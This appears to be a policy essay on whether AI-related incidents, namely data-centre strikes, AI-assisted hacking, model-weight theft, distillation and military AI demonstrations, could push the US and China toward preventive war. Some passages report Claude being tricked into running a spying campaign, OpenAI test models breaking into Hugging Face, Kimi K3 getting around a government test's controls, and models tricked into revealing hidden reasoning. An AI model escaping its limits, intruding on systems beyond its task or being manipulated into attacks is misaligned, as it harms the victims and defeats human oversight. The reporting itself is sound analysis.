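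The strikes show that a state with fairly cheap drones can put large data centres out of service for days. They are weaker evidence of whether a government would attack one in peacetime, because Iran was already at war and hitting Amazon added little to the retaliation it could expect. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, or the United States bombed one in Inner Mongolia, it could itself start a war between nuclear powers.

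## Could an AI-enabled cyberattack set off a wider crisis?

States hack one another far more often than they bomb one another, and since 2025 some hackers have used AI to do much of the work. A cyber incident involving AI may be a deliberate attack by a state or criminals, an accident in which an AI system breaks into computers that nobody told it to enter, or a developer's disclosure that its model has a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused.

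A government that fears a rival's future power should draw different conclusions from an attack, an accident and a disclosure. An attack shows what the attackers want and which tools they could get, but the tools may come from another country. An accident shows that a developer has a capable model but could not fully control it, so the developer's country might also struggle to use its lead. A disclosure is the most direct evidence of what a country's own developers can do, if outsiders can check it.

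### A spying campaign that used an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

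The hackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping to test defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and preparing to use it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

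American officials could reasonably worry about what such a group would do with a better model. But they learned little about China's own AI, because the hackers had used an American product. The campaign may have been weak evidence that Chinese models were worse at this kind of work, since the hackers would presumably have preferred an equally good Chinese model, which would not have left records with a company in San Francisco. However, Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and the group may also have used other models.

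### How much did AI matter in the Binance theft?

In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the company traced the attack back to June, when an employee downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. In September the hackers tricked a second engineer with a fake job interview, which included a video call with the head of a company that did not exist. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two colleagues. The theft began nine days later and lasted almost four hours.

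Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded that AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). The security executive Ori Segal disagreed, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool belonged to the victim and that the other steps needed no AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" such thefts soon, which implies that most of its effect is still to come.

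Segal has the stronger case, based on what Binance has published. Fake interviews and doctored downloads are old tricks, and AI appears in only one step of a plan that took more than four months. An exchange that has just lost billions also has some reason to blame a new technology.

The theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, was hardly evidence that the country was heading for a decisive lead in AI. Even if the thieves kept all $6.3 billion, it would pay for only about 170 megawatts of data centre capacity at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, less than the roughly 206 megawatts OpenAI needed for the chips that trained Astra. North Korea would also have to smuggle the chips in.

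### Accidents and disclosures

The clearest accident so far came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies are American, so the incident did not set one country against another. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because the more restricted American models proved less useful. A month later a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the controls of a British government test. A foreign government that studied both incidents would conclude that developers in both countries have capable models that sometimes escape their limits, but would learn little about who is ahead.

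On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in software. The company decided not to release it to the public, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment*. Many of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 10 or even 20 years, Ma Jun wrote in *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案* ("World nervous about AI bug-hunting, China offers a new approach"), an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A month later OpenAI announced a specialised hacking model in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) and offered it only to selected defenders.

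Astra's "critical" rating for cybersecurity followed in September. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserves that rating for a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

These announcements are more credible than Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era". Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos, OpenAI delayed Astra, and software makers can confirm reported flaws. A model that understands code well enough to find flaws that experts missed for 20 years is probably useful for AI research too, so the disclosures should raise a rival's estimate of p, the probability of a decisive lead, but not by much, because several developers reached similar abilities within months of one another.

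Disclosing hacking ability could also give a rival a reason to act sooner. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. Suppose that Chinese saboteurs depend on such flaws, and that the repairs will cut e, their chance of stopping an American AI project, from 0.3 to 0.15 within a year. If Beijing puts p at 0.40 and the loss at 100 units, the expected benefit of sabotage is 12 units now and 6 units a year later. If sabotage also has a downside of 10 units, it is worthwhile now but not in a year, which would give Beijing a deadline like Israel's at Osirak. However, nothing published suggests that Beijing reasons this way, and its saboteurs could get better tools, which would keep e from falling.

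Some Chinese analysts did see Mythos as a matter of national power. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign scholars generally regard as part of the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) warned that the breakthrough and the concentration of power in a few technology giants could intensify geopolitical competition.

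### Beijing's reaction in September 2026

On 8 September the Californian security firm Calif published a video of a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) spreading through the Chinese app WeChat. Calling a phone was enough to take over its WeChat account, even if nobody answered, and that account could then call the owner's friends. Calif claims in *WeWorm* (2026) that a real attack could have reached more than a billion phones or accounts.

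Calif's team found the flaw with AI and wrote the first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif says a project like this once took a larger team months. Its own timeline is a little slower, with the engineers learning of the flaw on 23 July and finishing the demonstration on 11 August, but WeChat banned their accounts for several days in between. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, about the flaw on 24 July, and by 28 August Tencent had blocked the attack for every user.

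The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded mildly. ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) quotes her as saying she was unfamiliar with the company's situation and favoured using AI for good. She had little to protest about, since nobody had used the worm against the public and Calif had helped fix the problem.

Five days after the demonstration, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI in an official journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks and put threats to the Communist Party's political control first. On hacking, he named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" and warned that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, putting China's critical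 infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Martin adds that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but that nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

Chen proposed strengthening China's defences and its AI industry together. In the translation Cowhig published as *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI a new arena of rivalry between major powers and wants China to treat it as a strategic industry. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) stressed his call for a system to prevent and control the risks. The essay shows that the leadership told its officials to respond to American hacking models by catching up. It cannot rule out sabotage, because a minister who runs a spy agency would be unlikely to announce such plans in a journal.

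China also rejected US calls to slow AI development while issuing its own warnings about AI (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). The Global Times called Anthropic's appeal for a slower pace a "Cold War" tactic. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said Chinese officials worry that the United States will use "security" to hold back their technology (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

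Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the same reporters that leaps in capability, alarming incidents and the automation of AI research had all made AI safety a higher priority for the government. He also said that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity than to a "god-in-a-box". If he is right, Chinese leaders see a model that finds software flaws as a dangerous tool that they need to regulate and acquire. Five months passed between the announcement of Mythos and Chen's essay, which is a long time if the government believed that a decisive American lead had begun.

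### Who did it, and did anyone order it?

Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an act, with enough confidence to respond. Investigators have to connect an intrusion to particular people, and those people to a government. When AI does the hacking, they must also find out which model did it and whether anyone told it to.

Investigators usually identify hackers from their habits, such as the code they reuse, the servers they rent, the hours they work and the mistakes they make in a foreign language. AI agents can hide the last two clues because they work around the clock and write fluently. The group in Anthropic's 2025 report also relied mostly on freely available security tools, which give investigators few clues about who used them.

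Skill used to be a clue as well, because few amateurs could match a government's hackers. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a state and a group of amateurs are equally likely to be responsible, and that the state is nine times as likely to manage an intrusion this skilled. The analyst should then be 90% confident that the state did it. If AI helps the amateurs enough that the state is only twice as likely to manage it, that confidence should fall to 67%. This is already a practical problem. Martin describes another Anthropic report, from September 2026, about a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

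Before AI hacking existed, some American officials wrongly suspected Iraq of a cyberattack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

AI can also leave better evidence. When hackers rent a model from a company, its staff can read their instructions on its servers. There is no such record if the hackers run an open model on their own computers. The Chinese government also has little reason to trust evidence held only by an American company.

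Accidents create a harder problem because they are difficult to prove. If the models that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese bank instead, the bank would have seen an attack coming from computers used by an American company. OpenAI would have explained that nobody ordered it. Chinese officials could have checked this only by studying OpenAI's internal records, which contain the secrets the company would least want to show them. The officials would also have known that a state could disguise a deliberate attack as a laboratory accident or as another country's work.

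A cyberattack's link to a government is often the hardest part to prove. Under the United Nations' International Law Commission's 2001 standard, a state is responsible for a private group's acts if the group was acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. To show this, investigators need evidence of orders or supervision, and intelligence agencies rarely publish what they have. Anthropic's 2025 report calls the hackers state-sponsored but gives no evidence for the connection, so a government that doubted the claim could not check it. AI agents may make the link even harder to prove, because an official can give an agent a broad goal without choosing, or even knowing about, each computer it enters.

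Identifying who is behind a cyberattack and naming them publicly can take days or months. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, two days after the theft. The FBI already knew the North Korean group it blamed, and anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency from one address to another. North Korea still denied the theft. American officials took 25 days to blame North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, and seven months to blame it for the 2017 WannaCry worm. Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 campaign, even though it held the records of what Claude had done, and about two months passed before it published its findings.

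Governments may be privately confident about who was behind an attack well before they accuse anyone in public. But leaders who feel they must respond within hours will often have to decide what to do before they know who was responsible.

### Why most cyberattacks don't lead to war

States have absorbed severe cyberattacks without going to war. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread worldwide from Ukraine and caused more than $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and the United States imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges. Iran did not respond to the Stuxnet worm with military strikes. After the Binance theft, American agencies asked the cryptocurrency industry to block the thieves' addresses, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

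The record is reassuring, but none of these attacks killed large numbers of people, and NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could be serious enough to bring in the whole alliance. The victims also did not see the attacks as a sign that they would permanently lose power, which is the fear behind preventive action.

An attack also gives a much better reason for retaliation than for stopping a rival's AI programme. A government that retaliates wants to punish those responsible or make them stop, and international law limits self-defence to what is necessary and proportionate. Wrecking a Chinese developer's data centre in reply to the 2025 campaign would have punished the wrong organisation and left the hackers' tool untouched, since Claude ran on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic removed the tool by banning the accounts. (An intrusion aimed at an AI company is a different matter, since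 the thieves might leave with the model itself.)

But an attack could make preventive action easier for a government that already wanted it. Suppose the government puts p, the rival's chance of a decisive lead, at 0.25, so that sabotaging the rival's project has an expected benefit of 7.5 units. The cost is 10, so the government holds back. Then hackers from the rival country black out several cities. The government learns nothing new about p, but its voters are furious and its allies are willing to help, which might cut the cost to 7. Sabotage is now worthwhile, and the government can describe it as retaliation. Such an attack would work mainly as a focal point. It would be most dangerous if the rival's AI developers had supplied the hackers' model, because the government could then punish the attack and prevent a decisive lead by striking the same target.

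A cyberattack could also widen a crisis that began over something else. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an exercise the center held with members of Congress on 21 July 2026. The members played the American government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations played the Chinese government. In the exercise, the agent attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and later attacked the software that schedules cargo.

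The attacker was trying to delay American forces, and the damage was temporary. But CSIS notes that leaders would have to judge whether such an attack was a signal, preparation for war or the start of one. They could wait weeks for investigators in peacetime, but with Taiwan under quarantine they might have only three days, with no word from the ports, to decide whether to send the fleet.

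## Would the theft of a model's weights provoke an attack?

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run the model on their own computers. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rival state that stole one could catch up immediately, and the victim might attack to win back its lead.

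### What a thief gets and what is still missing

Stolen weights are of little use without chips, and a thief with far fewer chips than the victim would get far less work out of the same model. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running one copy takes about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory and the model needs some extra memory to run. If China used all of Huawei's site at Horinger, which Epoch AI rates as equal to 81,000 H100s, it could run roughly 5,000 copies of the stolen model at once. Colossus 2 in Tennessee could run about 70,000.

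The weights also don't include the training data, the methods or the model that the victim is training next. Developers keep their methods in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, according to a RAND report on protecting them. That makes the methods harder to guard than weights, but it also means a thief can't steal them all at once. A thief with only the weights would have a good model that soon went out of date.

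The thief could still learn a lot from the stolen model, for example by training other models on its answers without limit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards, and that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for today's models, since DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts China only a few months behind. But if a stolen model could do AI research without people, it could work out much of the know-how the thief lacked, and the thief would mainly lack chips.

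### Theft calms one side and alarms the other

With the values used earlier, a state that is behind and puts its rival's chance of a decisive lead, p, at 0.40 can expect a benefit of 12 units from sabotage and a loss of 10, so it should act. If its spies then steal the rival's best model and p falls to 0.20, the benefit drops to 6 and the state should hold back. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A government that believed this would have less reason to fear coming second. By the same reasoning, a leading state that suddenly made its weights impossible to steal could alarm a rival that had been counting on theft.

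Theft could end a monopoly on AGI faster than any research programme, and Burdette and Demelash see protecting a monopoly as the likelier motive for preventive war. In the AI 2027 scenario, which includes such a theft, the United States responds with cyberattacks. But the victim can't take the weights back. About a week after Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers in 2023, somebody posted the weights online, where anyone could copy them. An attack could at most disable the data centres that run the stolen model.

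Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on the size of the lead, the thief's computing power and how soon the victim finds out. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Each month of lead is worth 3 units to the victim, and the thief's chips determine how much of the lead it can cancel. Sabotage has a 40% chance of working at first but only 10% after six months, because by then the thief has spread copies of the stolen model around and used it to improve its own.

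| Case | Lead | Share the thief can cancel | Loss from the theft | Chance sabotage works | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead, many chips, quick discovery | 24 months | 50% | 36 | 40% | 14.4 |
| Small lead | 4 months | 50% | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Few chips | 24 months | 10% | 7.2 | 40% | 2.9 |
| Late discovery | 24 months | 50% | 36 | 10% | 3.6 |

If the drawbacks of sabotage add up to 10 units, it is justified only in the first case. The second case is closest to the situation in 2026. But the table gives every month of lead the same value. A president who believed that the last four months before superintelligence would decide everything might value them at 100 units, and sabotage would then be worth 20 units even with a small lead.

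An attack's chance of success also depends on the thief's computing power. A thief with many chips does more damage to the victim's position, but if it spreads them over dozens of sites, the victim has little hope of disabling enough of them. A few very large data centres would be the most tempting target.

The victim also has milder options than an attack, such as cutting off the thief's supply of chips or releasing its own next model sooner. The United States did something similar after the theft of its plutonium bomb design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design to Soviet intelligence in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, before Washington understood the theft. Fuchs confessed the following January. Within days President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, though he was responding mostly to the Soviet test.

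### How would the victim find out?

A thief can copy weights without changing the original file, so nobody may ever notice the theft, as SecurityWeek points out. The best chance of catching the thief is while the data is leaving. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies two advantages for the defender: weights are large, and a server that runs a language model normally sends out only text. But customers make an enormous number of requests every day, which gives the thief cover.

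A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second, and a flow of that size from the wrong machine would be easy to notice. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would be much easier to hide among the model's ordinary answers, but it would take almost four months, and by then the victim might have a better model. These limits don't apply to an employee who walks out with a hard drive.

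The victim may learn of the theft from an informer, from its own spies, or from a foreign model that makes the same unusual mistakes as the stolen one. This can take a long time. In May 2022 a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account, and Google discovered the copying about a year and a half later.

Companies that discover a breach have good reasons to keep quiet about it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later. A company preparing to sell shares would have even more reason to stay silent. In July 2026, after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reportedly waited ten days to tell Hugging Face (James, 2026,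 *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

Governments sometimes play down espionage too. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers linked to Beijing broke into American phone networks and may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans for sanctions over the intrusions because officials feared they would endanger a trade deal. A government that held back from sanctions over this breach would need a much stronger reason to attack a data centre over stolen model weights.

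The most dangerous discovery might be an intruder who still has access to a company's systems. Someone who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them, and SecurityWeek warns of both theft and manipulation. A company that caught a foreign hacker during a training run could not easily tell whether it had interrupted a theft or the start of sabotage.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

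The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None has come to light at a leading developer since then, but a smaller case came close. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company said in its first notice that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (Yam News' *警惕AI資安風險*, 2026). About a month later it admitted that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a few accounts (Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

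*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a criminal group seeking money. Customers' half-finished models would not shift the balance of power between states. The case is more useful as evidence of how long detection can take. Fireworks was actively looking, with professional help, and still needed weeks to learn that intruders had reached its customers' models.

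Two other incidents that month involved leading developers. The security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion exposed no weights or source code (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Business software is usually easier to enter than the servers that hold a model, so the test is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights.

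OpenAI staff found a recording device in a San Francisco conference room around 30 September. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding it there to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the charge is true, the engineer was seeking know-how that a thief couldn't get from the weights.

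### How secure are the weights now?

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at the first level can stop amateurs, one at the third can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at the fifth could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops, but that developers will probably confine them to data centres.

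Progress towards the fifth level is at an early stage. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in May 2026. Some developers have committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, which is about the third level, while others have made no public commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts may therefore mean that no government has tried hard enough, or that one has succeeded and nobody has noticed or admitted it.

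### Distillation as a slower kind of theft

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can collect those outputs as an ordinary customer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. The White House made a broader accusation in April. In July American officials threatened investigations and sanctions after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and the Chinese commerce ministry responded in a statement translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

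On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused those three companies, together with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes what each company allegedly took. Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and others allegedly tricked models into revealing hidden reasoning. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's famously low training cost left out the cost of data it got this way. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

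China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common practice and said some American companies had distilled Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, but also offered to discuss the matter. In private talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete promises, according to an American official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

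The same official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The volume of data doesn't settle the dispute. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, they came to 16 billion, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain the model underlying R1. But even a small number of good examples can be valuable in the later stages of training. In 2024, according to AsiaOne, researchers in Shanghai used just 10,750 examples, built from answers by OpenAI's o1, to train an Alibaba model further.

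Washington can slow China down by catching fraudulent accounts if it is right about distillation, and that is far safer than sabotage. If the Chinese developers are right, blocking accounts will achieve less than American officials hope, and they may then look for harsher measures. So far they have used accusations and threats of sanctions. Distillation is also a poor trigger for an attack because it happens through millions of small exchanges, which makes the loss harder to date than the accusation.

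### Why open models make most thefts matter less

A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best model whose weights are already public. Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind the leading American ones, so they would gain little by stealing last year's American model. An American spy would likewise gain little by stealing a Chinese model whose weights were already public.

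Theft matters most for models that a company has not released. A thief who took Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, could have used it to attack software before anyone repaired the flaws it could find. A developer might also use a much stronger model internally for months, and that model would be the most valuable to steal. The victim would have to admit that the model existed to complain publicly about the theft, which could alarm other rivals who had not known how far ahead the victim was.

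## Would a demonstration of military AI frighten a rival into acting?

Spies can seldom tell a government exactly what a rival's secret AI model can do. A weapon that works in front of witnesses is stronger evidence of a rival's abilities, and the Soviet Union twice gave the United States such evidence early in the Cold War.

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust. Scientists concluded that it came from an atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union had tested five days earlier. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. Few states have had a better opportunity for preventive war, because the United States had well over a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any. Some officials wanted such a war, including the navy secretary, Francis Matthews. He called for it in a speech in August 1950,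 and the administration disowned him.

But a secret American military study had found in May 1949 that even 133 atomic bombs, dropped on 70 Soviet cities, would not by themselves make Moscow surrender. The Soviet army might also have overrun Western Europe in response. In the earlier calculation, e (the chance that an attack works) was low and C (its cost) was high. President Truman chose to build a hydrogen bomb and, once the Korean War had begun, to rearm on a huge scale. Burdette and Demelash think states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to break one, but the United States did not attack to keep its nuclear monopoly.

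Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, was even easier to verify, because amateur radio operators could hear its signal. Its rocket was a version of an intercontinental missile. Moscow had announced a successful test of that missile in August, but the announcement drew far less attention than the satellite. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many it had. Many Americans came to believe in a large "missile gap", and Soviet boasting encouraged that belief. In 1961 satellite photographs showed only a handful of Soviet launchers. By then the United States had founded NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and had sped up its own missile programmes.

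### What could an AI demonstration prove?

| Demonstration | What it would prove | What a rival would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of drones attack together without pilots | The software can coordinate them in those conditions | Whether it copes with jamming, and how many drones the owner can build |
| AI picks targets quickly in a real war | A small staff can plan many strikes a day | How it would do against a stronger opponent |
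| AI finds a hidden submarine or mobile missile | It found that one, on that day | Whether it could find all of them at once |
| AI breaks a code | That code is unsafe | Which other codes the owner can read |

The most alarming possibility is a "wonder weapon", a term Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND use for a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told American senators that AGI might suddenly produce one. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his example, a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a "splendid" first strike destroys all of an enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them.

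Nobody could fully demonstrate such a weapon without starting a war. An attack on a practice network would prove little about the rival's real one, and an attack on part of the real network would show the rival which weaknesses to repair. Any safe demonstration would therefore be partial, and the rival would have to guess what else the weapon could do, much as Americans guessed at the number of Soviet missiles.

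### Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike reliable?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time, and thousands of sensors, weapons and people would all have to work as planned.

Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90%, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives to hit the attacker's cities.

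The attacker also couldn't be sure that the 99.9% figure was right. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need about 3,000 successful trials in a row. Navies can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime, but they can't rehearse destroying them all at once. Fearon accepts that AI might improve the simulations, but it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

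The defender can make the attacker's problem harder. If it adds 900 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, the attacker has 1,000 targets to hit. It can also choose routes for its missile trucks by tossing a coin, because even a superintelligence couldn't predict the toss without information it has no way to get. Its missiles can change course unpredictably in flight. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if AI made the oceans transparent, the Americans could move missile submarines to Lake Superior and the Russians theirs to Lake Baikal, where no hostile navy could hunt them.

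A government that watched a rival's AI find one submarine would therefore learn something important, but it would not have evidence that it was about to lose its whole deterrent. Using decoys and dispersing its missiles would also be more useful than bombing a data centre, because these measures protect the missiles whether or not the rival's AI keeps improving. Fearon expects states to respond this way, as they did during the Cold War.

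Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. A state can reroute its trucks the same day, but it needs years to build a new submarine, and if it felt exposed in the meantime it might take reckless measures. Fearon mentions one, which is to program missiles before launch so that they need no further contact with their commanders. This would protect the missiles from hackers but also make them impossible to call back.

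The argument also doesn't cover every kind of war. For example, Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Washington might fear that outcome after an impressive Chinese demonstration, even if its nuclear weapons were safe.

### Fear during a crisis

Leaders might fear a disarming strike even if it would not work. Kreps and colleagues think this fear could be enough to motivate preventive action. Fearon considers a premeditated nuclear strike unlikely, but he too sees a danger that each side in an intense crisis will fear that the other will move first.

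Suppose that a state would lose 160 units if its rival struck first, 120 if it struck first itself, and nothing if both held back. It should strike only if it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to attack. Then the rival shows that it can track mobile missiles. The state concludes that it would now lose 240 units if the rival struck first, because fewer of its own missiles would survive to limit the damage or force a ceasefire. This lowers the threshold to 50%. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to move early, which gives the state more reason to fear an attack.

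An attack made for this reason would be preemptive. It would target missiles and command posts, and might not target AI laboratories. The same demonstration would be much more dangerous during a standoff over Taiwan than in a quiet year, when neither side expects an attack.

A small experiment gives some reason to doubt that information about a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two wargames from 2023 in which 29 players with long experience in national security faced a fictional nuclear rival. Players who knew the rival's level of AI chose much the same early responses as players who didn't. However, with so few players, only a large difference would have been noticeable. The players also read about the AI in an intelligence estimate rather than seeing a demonstration, such as the AI finding their submarines.

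### Drones over Russia and targeting in Iran

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, launched from trucks that had carried them deep into Russia. The drones damaged or destroyed bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said AI helped drones finish the mission if they lost their signal. Russia responded with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. The raid had not hit Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, so Russia could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. Russia was also already at war, so its response is a poor guide to how a state at peace would react.

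The United States gave a larger display of military AI when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. AI marks possible targets and suggests aircraft or missiles to hit them, and a person orders the strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000 people.

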